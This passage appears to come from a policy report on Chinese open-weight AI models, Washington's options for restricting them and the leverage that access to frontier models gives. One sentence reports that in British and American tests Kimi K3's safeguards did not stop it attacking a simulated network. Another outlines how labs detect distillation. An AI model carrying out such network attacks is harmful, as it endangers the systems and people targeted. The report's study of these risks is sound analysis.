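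A third possibility is that the labs are preparing to keep their best models for paying customers. DeepSeek's policy is strictest for frontier models, which are also the ones it could charge most for. ChinaTechNews warns that overseas users could be limited to using these models as a hosted service. MiniMax has clearer commercial reasons. Nobody else can sell access to M4 until MiniMax publishes the weights, and the company had already tried to ban unapproved commercial use of an earlier model. 财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026) reported that MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 48 percent after M4's launch.

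M4 also weakens one of the usual reasons for publishing weights, that Chinese labs don't have enough chips to serve everyone themselves. MiniMax says that M4 on Huawei's 950DT chip handles three times as much text as Kimi K3.1 does on Nvidia's GB300, at the same speed for each user. If that holds in ordinary use, MiniMax depends less than Moonshot on other companies to host its models.

So far, however, MiniMax isn't charging like a company that wants to exploit its position. *MiniMax 发布旗舰模型 M4* (文, 2026) gives overseas prices of $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens, so a job with a million of each would cost $3.90, compared with $6 on Qwen4-Max and $12 on Kimi K3.1 Pro. MiniMax also weakened the hosted model, making it less useful to security firms that might have paid for the withheld abilities. A company with purely commercial aims would have kept the weights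 private and sold the full model. MiniMax's choices therefore point to concern about misuse or regulators, and its decision to offer the withheld abilities only to domestic institutions suggests that regulators played a part.

Better evidence of a lab's motives will come when a rival publishes an equally capable model. Withholding the weights will then do little to protect the public, so a lab worried about misuse should release its own, while a lab that wants the revenue will find another reason to wait. Keeping back a model rated L1 in all four areas would also suggest a commercial motive, since the lab's own rules would give it no safety reason to do so. If M4's weights come out only when its successor goes on sale, the safety evaluations will look like an excuse for the delay.

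Labs may set these conditions out of concern about misuse, concern about regulators, or both. The two motives currently lead to the same behaviour, so distinguishing them would require seeing how labs respond when the government's position changes. If Beijing's final export catalogue keeps the automatic licence for open releases and the labs then relax their own conditions, they were probably responding to officials. If DeepSeek's committee refuses a release that the ministry would have allowed, the committee is more likely to be concerned about misuse itself.

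### Who would notice a breach

DeepSeek's policy is an internal company framework, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). Outsiders therefore have no right to enforce it, and the company can change it at any time.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The committee may invite outside experts but doesn't have to. DeepSeek keeps the people who test a model separate from those who manage its release, which makes it harder for a product team to influence the results. But the committee that makes the decision includes people who want the product to succeed, and its members work for a company that founder Liang Wenfeng controls.

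DeepSeek also has wide discretion over the comparison. Models can be as uneven as Kimi K3, so the choice of test can change a model's tier. A rival's hosted model may also refuse dangerous tasks because of its safeguards, while DeepSeek tests its own model without any. Unless the testers correct for this, they will underestimate the frontier and put their own model in too high a tier. That error would make the policy stricter than intended, but a lab in a hurry to publish could as easily put its model in a lower tier by choosing tests on which it does badly.

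智东西 reports that, for open releases, DeepSeek's licence and acceptable-use terms are meant to cover the harms in all four areas. But DeepSeek's usual MIT licence doesn't restrict what people do with a model, so the company would have to add conditions or rely on a separate document that people who download the weights never have to sign.

Outsiders will be able to check some of this. DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose model, confirming that it did the assessment and summarizing the results and its reasons for the release. People will notice if a card is missing or vague. Anyone with enough hardware can also run the published weights without filters and repeat the tests. They might find that DeepSeek underestimated a danger, but by then it would be too late to withdraw the model.

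Nobody outside DeepSeek can make the same check on a model it withholds. ChinaTechNews notes that the company doesn't promise to publish its full safety-margin analyses, so users would have to take its word that a model was too dangerous to release. 刘 doubts that companies will keep safety promises that conflict with profit, and is thinking of a lab that publishes weights it should withhold. Countries that depend on open weights also have to worry that a lab will publish too little and give safety as the reason.

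## What Washington can do about Chinese open models

Once a Chinese lab publishes a model's weights, neither the lab nor the United States can recall them. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints, the places a model or its inputs have to pass through. Before a release, a Chinese lab needs advanced chips and may train on the answers of American models. After the release, most users get the model through a download site or a cloud company, many of which are American.

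None of the measures available to Washington would stop a foreign ministry from running a copy of a Chinese model it already has. They differ in how they would affect ministries that rent access to a model, and in how they would affect the next model.

| American measure | A Chinese model rented from an American cloud | The next Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on US government use | Stays, unless the cloud drops it to protect federal sales | Little effect |
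| Order to American download sites and clouds | Lost | Available from sites elsewhere |
| Sanctions on the developer | At risk, depending on the licence | Later, if suppliers and banks leave |
| Limits on chips | Stays | Later or weaker |
| Defences against distillation | Stays | Possibly weaker |
| Agreement with Beijing | Probably stays | Possibly never published |

### Why restrict them at all

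On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* describes attackers who paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. If new open models were banned, these attackers could still use existing ones or buy illicit access to other models.

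The worry about future models is more serious. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that Zhipu, the maker of GLM, copied the hacking abilities of leading American models, and warns that labs have released such copies without comparable safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the British and American tests of Kimi K3 independently support part of the concern, since K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attacking a simulated network.

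Supporters of open models mostly accept that the risk exists. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August concedes that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. According to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, more than 230 companies and organisations have signed it. The letter argues that defenders need models comparable to those the attackers have. Hugging Face, for example, needed a Chinese model to analyse last summer's attack. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge researcher whom Hall interviewed, says that some companies give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

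Two other replies are weaker. Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers would probably not keep malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable models. He may be right, but that isn't an objection to a measure that also slows Chinese developers. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face wants more attention paid to the system around a model, such as what an agent has permission to do and whether it runs in an isolated environment. This would prevent many accidents but not deliberate misuse, because an attacker chooses the agent's permissions.

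Some people would restrict only the dangerous models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and supported compulsory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of openness that depend on a risk assessment. Washington could impose either scheme on an American lab but not on one in Beijing. Its testers had access to Kimi K3 before the weights were released only because Moonshot had already put the model on its own servers.

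### Federal agencies and their suppliers

The government has the most control over what it buys. On 20 October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order requiring civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the department used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which allows officials to exclude a supplier they consider a security risk. The order is dated 24 July and gives agencies 60 days to request exceptions. If the 60 days began then, the deadline passed four weeks before the order was published.

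Most of the risks DHS lists come from DeepSeek's app and its servers in China, which collect personal data that Chinese authorities could demand. An agency that runs the weights on its own machines avoids those risks, but DHS says the models themselves may also contain malware or other vulnerabilities. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek, which Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, expects to be hard to trace. It does not cover private computers or personal use.

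Congress may go further. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill from 1 October, would keep federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern" or software that relies on them. The Senate's annual defence bill would have the Pentagon exclude models associated with ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Xiaomi (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Neither bill was law in mid-October.

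The Senate text also covers "derivative models", which owe a substantial part of their weights or training data to a listed company's model. Cursor's Composer 2, which started from Kimi K2.5, would probably count. So might a small model that an American company had trained on Qwen's answers without using Qwen's weights. A supplier would have to keep a separate product for the Pentagon or stop using Chinese models altogether, and Zhou expects some companies to become more cautious even where the law doesn't apply to them. A Polish or Korean firm that sells software to the American military would face the same choice, but other foreign users would be unaffected.

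### Download sites and clouds

A general ban would have to apply to people who have no contract with the government. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what such a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* suggests that Washington can regulate access to open models through the companies that distribute and host them. People download the weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run the models on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all four companies are subject to American law. The article compares this to gun control, which some criminals evade but which still makes guns harder to get.

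This is right for ordinary customers. Most companies would not search for a mirror of a banned model, and those that rent access have no copy to fall back on. A determined attacker could still get the model through ModelScope in China, a foreign cloud or a hard drive. Officials would also have to decide whether the ban covers derivatives. If it didn't, anyone could evade it by making a trivial change to the weights and renaming the model.

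The most likely legal basis is the Commerce Department's power to block technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries, which it used in 2024 to ban sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software. That power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which exempts "informational materials". Federal judges relied on the exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's measures against TikTok, and a company that offers free downloads would surely cite it.

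By mid-October 2026, Washington had not used this power against Chinese open models, partly because doing so would hurt American companies, which do most of their open-model spending on Chinese models. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that a ban would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and cites American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices for buyers.

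A customer in Brazil who rents Kimi from an American host would have to move to a host elsewhere, as would all of that host's other foreign customers. Washington would then have less influence over them, because they would no longer be using an American service.

### Blacklists and sanctions

Washington can also act against the developer. Nobody may send controlled American goods, software or technology to a foreign organisation on the Commerce Department's Entity List without a licence. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. China's foreign ministry responded by urging the United States to stop "weaponizing" trade and technology, according to Global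 Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that it seemed certain some Chinese technology companies would be listed. According to Zhou, Washington had still not listed any open-weight lab over distillation as of mid-October.

Putting a Chinese lab on the Entity List hurts it mainly by cutting it off from American chips and software. The list restricts what people send to the lab, so it doesn't cover downloading the lab's models, although SiliconANGLE describes a listing as effectively a ban on American companies using them without a licence. American companies went on using Zhipu's models after Washington listed it in January 2025, and Coinbase moved routine work to Zhipu's GLM 5.2 a year and a half later.

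Treasury sanctions are harsher, because they can bar Americans from all dealings with a company and frighten foreign banks into dropping it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the White House could sanction Chinese labs that publish frontier models. The effect on users would depend on the licence. DeepSeek's MIT licence requires no contact with DeepSeek, so a host could argue that it was not dealing with the company. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosts to sign an agreement with Moonshot, which included the clause to earn revenue. If Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, American hosts could not sign, and a host in Singapore that needs dollars might decide not to. K3 would therefore be easier to remove from the market than a DeepSeek model.

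The sanctions Washington has imposed are much smaller. On 19 October, the State Department penalised five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing trade secrets, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026). They include Ding's start-up and MiraclePlus, an incubator that had invested in it, but no leading model lab. The department accused the start-up of "significant theft of trade secrets", a phrase from the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2023 law. Officials could try to use that law to punish a lab for distillation, but they would have to show that the answers a company sells to customers can be its trade secrets.

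### Chips in other people's data centres

American export controls have long kept the best chips out of China, but Chinese labs could rent them in other countries. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

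A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end this. It uses the department's ordinary authority over exports and covers chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and in five others (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Because it is an interim final rule, it binds companies before the department settles the final text. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect America's lead.

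The labs expect it to hurt. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told reporters that its usual six months between major releases could grow to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out about two months behind the closed frontier. If each new Moonshot model did the same, and a user had nothing else to switch to, the average lag would be:

lag at release + half the interval between releases

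If a model is two months behind on the day of release, its user's average lag is two months plus half the time between releases. That is five months with a release every six months, and eight with one a year. With yearly releases, the user would be 14 months behind just before each new one. In practice, other labs publish in between, and Moonshot also releases intermediate versions such as K3.1. But the rule applies to all the Chinese labs, and with fewer chips they might also be further behind on the day of release.

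The labs will adapt to some extent. On 23 November, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which builds on a model with 750 billion weights and, according to the company, performs like one with two or three trillion. Just Security argues that export controls can buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open releases spread each advance to developers everywhere. That is true of methods that have already been found, but training the next flagship model still takes a great many chips in one place.

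The rule has mixed effects on third countries. Data centres in Asia have begun to look for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 percent within weeks, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19. The drop fits a loss of Chinese demand but could have other causes. A ministry that rents chips to run an open model may pay less for a while, but it may also wait longer for a better model.

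### Distillation

In distillation, a lab asks a strong model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This saves the lab much of the work of discovering how to make a model produce such answers. Labs often distil their own large models into cheaper versions. American companies object when a competitor secretly distils their models, against their terms of service.

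In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Google reported a 100,000-query attack on Gemini, according to Lawfare. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo covered by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, a joint advisory on Chinese distillation by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu to the accused companies, described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

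The Chinese embassy called the White House's accusation "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*). China's commerce ministry attributes the labs' progress to long-term basic research and sustained investment, according to Xinhua.

The counts are reasonable evidence that the labs collected the data, but they don't show how much it helped. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the text in a training run of 40 trillion. Even a small number of good examples can make a large difference, though, because labs use such data late in training, when a model that has already been trained on most of the internet learns how to work through a problem.

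The models' abilities don't settle the question either. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 at front-end coding, which would be hard for a lab that had only imitated Fable 5. But K3 did far worse on the hardest mathematics and on long cyber operations, where a model has to work out many steps on its own. These results are roughly what one would expect from a lab that does strong work of its own and borrows some of the rest, but also from a lab with too few chips.

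A better test began in 2026, when the American companies started to make distillation difficult. Anthropic said in October that its new methods had cut the data harvested from Claude by about 90 to 99 percent. Zhou writes that these include restricting changes to the record of a conversation, detecting bulk collection, banning accounts and charging for suspicious requests. The company says its false alarm rate is below 0.1 percent. If that rate applies to customers, hundreds of innocent ones in every million could still be flagged. People who reach Claude through resellers in poorly served countries are probably more likely than most to look suspicious.

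These results bear on whether the government needs to do more. Just Security argued that the government should impose penalties because companies' technical defences had not changed the labs' incentives. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested after Anthropic's announcement that such defences could reduce the need for intervention. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports that the April memo mainly promised to warn American companies, help them coordinate and explore ways to hold foreign entities accountable. Lawfare doubted that these measures would frighten anyone in China.

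There are early signs that the defences against distillation work. Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion weights, in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told reporters that the defences were part of the reason and that the chip rule could push the launch into 2027, but a single anonymous account is thin evidence. Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax M4 came out after Anthropic's announcement, but their developers could have gathered the data months earlier. The flagship models of spring 2027 should provide better evidence, although the chip rule will make it hard to tell which measure slowed them.

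If the American agencies are right about distillation, restricting access to American models will also make later Chinese models worse. A country that lost access to Claude and relied on Chinese open models instead would then have a worse substitute. An order like the one of June 2026, which shut out foreign users in general, would have this effect even if nobody in Washington intended it. The decline would be limited, because Chinese labs can still learn from one another's published models and from American open models such as Amazon's Ergo. If the Chinese government is right about distillation, the restrictions will hardly affect the quality of Chinese models.

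### Talks with Beijing

Washington could prevent a Chinese release only through an agreement with Beijing. The president could make one without Congress, and China could carry out its side by using the export catalogue to end automatic licences for the strongest models. Such a deal would be unusually easy to check because weights are published openly, whereas a secret training run is hard to see from outside.

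Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and again in the United States in September, when Hall expected AI safety to be on the agenda. The September meeting led to a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. After a further meeting in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

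None of these reported results limits open weights. The leaders may have discussed the subject privately, and the new dialogue would be the natural place to raise it. In October, China's commerce ministry urged Washington to make good use of the dialogue, in the same statement that threatened "all necessary measures" over the DeepSeek order.

Both governments have reasons to want a limit on models that help people attack computer networks, since either could be the target. Under a wider limit, China would lose much of the goodwill it earns from free models, so Beijing would want something in return, most obviously chips. It would probably also insist that American companies stop publishing comparable models. Washington has no ready way to make them stop, since even the withdrawn Biden-era rule exempted published weights.

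If the United States and China did agree to stop the release of strong open models, countries outside the talks would lose the most. Those two countries make the best open models, so a ministry in Nairobi, for example, would have to ask one of them for access to the next strong model. Under every other American measure, it could still download the next Chinese model, though perhaps late and from an unfamiliar site.

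## When dependence on a foreign model gives leverage

Leverage is the ability to change another state's conduct by granting, withholding or threatening to withhold something it needs. A Kenyan ministry that can download the next strong Chinese model has less to fear from Washington, but it may still need an American model for some of its work. If Washington wants something from Kenya, the American lead in AI gives it leverage only if losing access would hurt Kenya more than complying would, and Kenya believes that Washington might cut it off.

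### Leverage, advantage, influence and market power

A country can benefit from better models without gaining leverage. If an American company designs a drug sooner because its model is better, the United States has an advantage, but no other government has changed its policy. A country can also have influence without leverage. Programmers who build on Qwen learn Alibaba's tools and may later buy its cloud services, but Beijing can't threaten to take back the weights they have downloaded. Similarly, Anthropic would have some market power, the ability to charge well above its costs, even if the US government had no say over whom it sold to.

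Leverage can come from an offer as well as a threat. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions attempts at the G7 to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced AI. A government that wants to join such a scheme has a reason to accommodate Washington.

### Who needs the trade more

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic theory in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Both sides gain from trade, but seldom equally, and either government can stop it. The side that would lose less can ask for something in return for letting it continue. Hirschman called this the influence effect. He distinguished it from the supply effect, by which imports make a country richer and better armed. The economic historian Eichengreen credits the book with founding what is now called geoeconomics.

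Hirschman's best-known example is Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. In 1938, more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, but less than 2 percent of Germany's trade was with Bulgaria. Germany could have managed without Bulgaria's crops, but Bulgaria could not quickly have found other buyers for them.

*Power and Interdependence* (1977), by Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, distinguishes sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much a disruption hurts before the affected country adapts, and vulnerability is how much it still hurts after the country has adapted as well as it can. A company whose software sends Claude a thousand requests an hour is very sensitive to a cut-off, because the software stops working at once. If the company can move to Kimi within a week and lose little quality, it is not very vulnerable.

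Vulnerability usually matters more in bargaining, since a government that expects to recover within a month can wait. Sensitivity matters in an emergency. A country that lost its best model for a week during a large cyberattack could suffer lasting harm.

### Whether a frontier model is a hub

Later work moved from pairs of trading countries to networks. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that global networks tend to concentrate in a few hubs because newcomers join where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

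Their main example of a chokepoint is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank that lost access could hardly do international business.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies this theory to frontier AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure behind them. This describes the control well but overstates how hard it is to leave. A bank in Warsaw can't usefully leave SWIFT on its own, because it needs other banks to receive its messages, but it can replace Claude with Kimi without anyone else switching. Farrell and Newman say their theory is unlikely to apply to commodities that many suppliers sell and that need no shared network. Frontier models fall somewhere in between,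 because they have few suppliers but their customers are only weakly tied to one another.

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a network position to gain a bargaining advantage "in a contained system". Open weights make AI a much less contained system. The older idea that leverage depends on whether a country has a good substitute therefore explains more about model access than the theory that leverage comes from controlling a network's hubs.

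The panopticon effect applies more readily to AI models. A ministry that drafts its negotiating position with a hosted American model sends that position to an American company, and Farrell and Newman found that the US government could legally compel internet companies to hand over information. The ministry might lose more if the US government obtained its position than if it were cut off from the model.

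### Why allies concede more than rivals

*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) begins by comparing severe sanctions that failed with milder economic pressure that worked. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, United Nations sanctions cost it about half its pre-war national product, yet it refused to withdraw. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel and demanded a freeze on new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the next election, and the new government agreed to the freeze. Israel faced a much smaller loss than Iraq and no military threat.

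Drezner's explanation is that governments think about future disputes as well as the current one. A rival expects its opponent to use any concession against it later, so it will endure a lot of harm to avoid conceding. An ally expects fewer such disputes and can weigh its immediate losses. The country making the threat is eager to coerce rivals, even when doing so causes it serious harm, but will threaten an ally only if the ally would lose far more than the threatening country would. Countries therefore threaten rivals often and gain little, while their rarer threats against allies tend to work. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) reports strong statistical support for this pattern, though from cases that long predate AI services.

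American leverage from model access should therefore be strongest over friendly countries. It should be weakest over China, both for Drezner's reason and because American labs mostly don't offer their services there, so Washington can't threaten to withdraw access that China doesn't officially have.

### What a cut-off would cost three users

The loss from a cut-off depends on what a user had and what it can get instead:

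loss = value of frontier access − value of the outside option + cost of switching

The outside option is the best substitute available after the cut-off. Each value is the user's gain over doing the work by hand, after paying for the service. The loss is seldom negative, because a user who would be better off with the substitute, even after the cost of switching, has usually switched already, as Coinbase did for its routine work.

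The figures below are assumptions to illustrate the calculation. A year of frontier access counts as 100 for each user. The columns can't be compared in money terms, because a cyber agency's 100 could be worth far more than a translation office's.

| | Bank's software team | National cyber-defence agency | Ministry's translation office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of frontier access | 100 | 100 | 100 |
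| Value of a current open model | 90 | 55 | 98 |
| Cost of switching | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| **Loss in the first year** | **18** | **60** | **5** |
| Loss in each later year, if the gap stays the same | 10 | 45 | 2 |
| First-year loss if open releases had stopped a year earlier | 38 | 75 | 5 |
| First-year loss with no open model at all | 78 | 95 | 23 |

The bank's programmers can do most of their work with an open model, but the bank has to test it on its own code before relying on it. Its switching cost of 8 is about a month's benefit. The translation office needs perhaps ten days to check a new model against old documents, and its readers would hardly notice the difference afterwards.

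For the cyber agency, routine work is assumed to account for 40 of the 100. Woodward and Rogoyski list several routine tasks that don't need a frontier model, including sorting logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to patch first. The other 60 comes from finding serious flaws before attackers do. The open model's share of that is set at a quarter, or 15, which may be too high, because Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at browser attacks in July.

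Open weights limit the leverage Washington can get from each user. Without an open model, the bank would lose 78 in the first year if Washington withdrew access, and it might accept a burdensome demand to avoid that. An open model reduces the loss to 18, so no threat to withdraw access could make the bank give up more than that. After the first year the limit falls to 10.

The limit rises if open releases stop while frontier models keep improving. In the earlier example of a year without new weights, the gap on Epoch AI's index tripled. If the bank's shortfall also triples, from 10 to 30, its first-year loss rises to 38, more than twice what it was before. The cyber agency's open model becomes useless against new attacks, and the agency's loss rises to 75. The translation office's loss does not rise.

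An open model is an outside option only for a country that can run it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that data centres in most countries lack the chips to run advanced models. If the bank has to rent its open model from an American host, Washington might be able to cut off both the frontier model and the substitute, and the bank's loss would then be close to 78.

### From a loss to a concession

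A loss gives leverage only if it exceeds the cost of giving in. A government that weighs the two should concede when:

chance of a cut-off × loss > cost of the demand + cost of inviting further demands

Suppose a country's users gain $2 billion a year from frontier access and on average resemble the bank's software team. A cut-off would cost them 18 percent of that, or $360 million, in the first year. Washington threatens a cut-off unless the country removes a Chinese supplier's equipment from its mobile network, which would cost $500 million. The country should refuse, even if it is sure that Washington will carry out the threat.

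If open releases had stopped a year earlier, the loss would be 38 percent, or $760 million. An ally that puts the cost of inviting further demands at $50 million would now concede, because conceding would cost it $550 million in total. A rival that puts that cost at $400 million would still refuse. The ally would also refuse if it thought a cut-off was only 50 percent likely, because its expected loss would then be $380 million.

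The calculation leaves out some losses. Woodward and Rogoyski note that a country without access falls behind competitors that still have it, which could matter a great deal to a small economy that sells digital services. The calculation also assumes that governments treat everything as tradeable. A War on the Rocks review of Richard Nephew's *The Art of Sanctions* argues that comparing each side's pain is misleading because it neglects states' reasons for inflicting or resisting it. Iraq's refusal supports this. The calculation should work better for demands about procurement or data rules than for those about territory or a government's survival.

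Washington also has to be willing to carry out its threat. Once the target has refused, a cut-off costs American companies revenue without winning the concession, and may be worth doing only as a warning to others. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the labs earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so withdrawing is commercially unattractive, although the June order showed that the government can override commercial preferences. A threat from Washington is more believable than the same threat from Anthropic, because the government would get the concession while the companies bear most of the direct cost.

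Cutting off a country's access may hurt the United States more through lost trust elsewhere than through lost sales in that country. CEPA, a Washington think-tank, expects that after the June cut-off it will be hard to persuade others that the United States is a reliable supplier. Kenya buys little, so cutting it off would lose few sales there, but customers in Germany and Japan would notice.

The government must also control the provider. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority for the June order plausible but the facts unclear. That control has to be precise, because a threat against one country works poorly if the company can carry it out only by cutting off everyone, as Anthropic did in June. Blocking a whole country's accounts should be easier than checking each user's nationality.

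Leverage also requires the target to believe that conceding will protect its access. In July, Fortune described American practice as a licensing regime that officials deny having, with opaque rules apparently invented as they go. A government that acts this way is frightening but hard to bargain with, because a ministry could give up its Chinese supplier to keep Claude, only for another American official to suspend Claude the next month.

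### Models compared with chips, clouds and payments

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that power over a chokepoint depends on market share, the cost of switching, existing stocks, and the time needed to approve a new supplier or build new capacity. By these measures, restricting access to hosted models works quickly but gives fairly weak leverage.

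| What the sender withholds | How fast it hurts | How users get round it | How soon a substitute appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted frontier models | Within minutes | Resellers and false accounts, though these are hard for a bank or ministry to use | Days or weeks for ordinary work; much longer for the hardest |
| Advanced chips | Over months or years | Smuggling, or renting chips in another country | Years |
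| Cloud services | Within minutes, for everything stored or run there | Resellers, on a small scale | Months or years, while users move data and software |
| Payment messaging | Within days | Banks in other countries, at extra cost | Years, because other banks have to switch too |

Losing a hosted service hurts at once because nobody can stockpile it. A ban on new chips hurts mainly when a country needs more capacity, since it can stockpile chips and those it already owns keep working. But chips take far longer to replace than a hosted service. Even when another manufacturer offers a comparable chip, users may have to rewrite software and retrain engineers.

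The United States has won its clearest AI concession so far through its control of chips, which, unlike open models, cannot be downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China to get American processors for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus.

Cloud services may give more leverage than models, because one provider can host a government's email, records and payroll. Moving them is slow, and servers, unlike models, can't be replaced with a free download. But cutting off cloud services would do so much damage that few allies would expect it in a dispute over a single contract.

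Payment networks have the strongest lock-in. Russia and China have built their own payment messaging systems, but each system reaches only the banks that have joined it. Washington needs European cooperation to act through SWIFT, which is under European Union jurisdiction, but it can give orders to Anthropic or OpenAI on its own.

These levers can reinforce one another. A country that runs Kimi on American chips in an American company's data centre has a substitute for Claude only while it can still use the chips and the data centre. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI programmes in which about 70 percent of projects had a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners were American. If Washington threatened to withhold chips and cloud services along with the models, open weights would limit its leverage much less. They would limit it most for a country that already had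 its own machines.

### Harder cases for the model

A threat to cut off access may work without being carried out. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) argues that studies of imposed sanctions underestimate economic pressure because many targets concede before sanctions are imposed. Counting cut-offs of AI models would underestimate American leverage in the same way. But we would also expect to see no cut-offs if Washington had no leverage. Better evidence would be a government that changed a policy after a private warning, though such warnings may stay secret for years.

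Even an unspoken threat can weaken leverage over time. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and after that it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on alternatives, and they expect AI to cause similar duplication, even among allies.

The loss model shows why a country might pay for a fallback even if nobody has threatened it. Suppose government and essential services account for $500 million of the country's $2 billion, and it has no machines that can run a strong open model. Buying them would reduce the loss from 78 percent of that $500 million to 18 percent, or by $300 million. If the chance of a cut-off is 10 percent a year, the machines save an average of $30 million a year. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that such infrastructure costs tens to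 low hundreds of millions of dollars. At the lower end, it would pay for itself within a few years.

A cut-off can also come without a demand. Drezner's definition of economic coercion requires a stated political demand, and the June order made no such demand of foreign governments. American chip controls on China likewise aim mainly to slow it down. In the model, the target suffers the full loss but can offer no concession to end it. Such measures can deny a country something valuable, but they don't use leverage.

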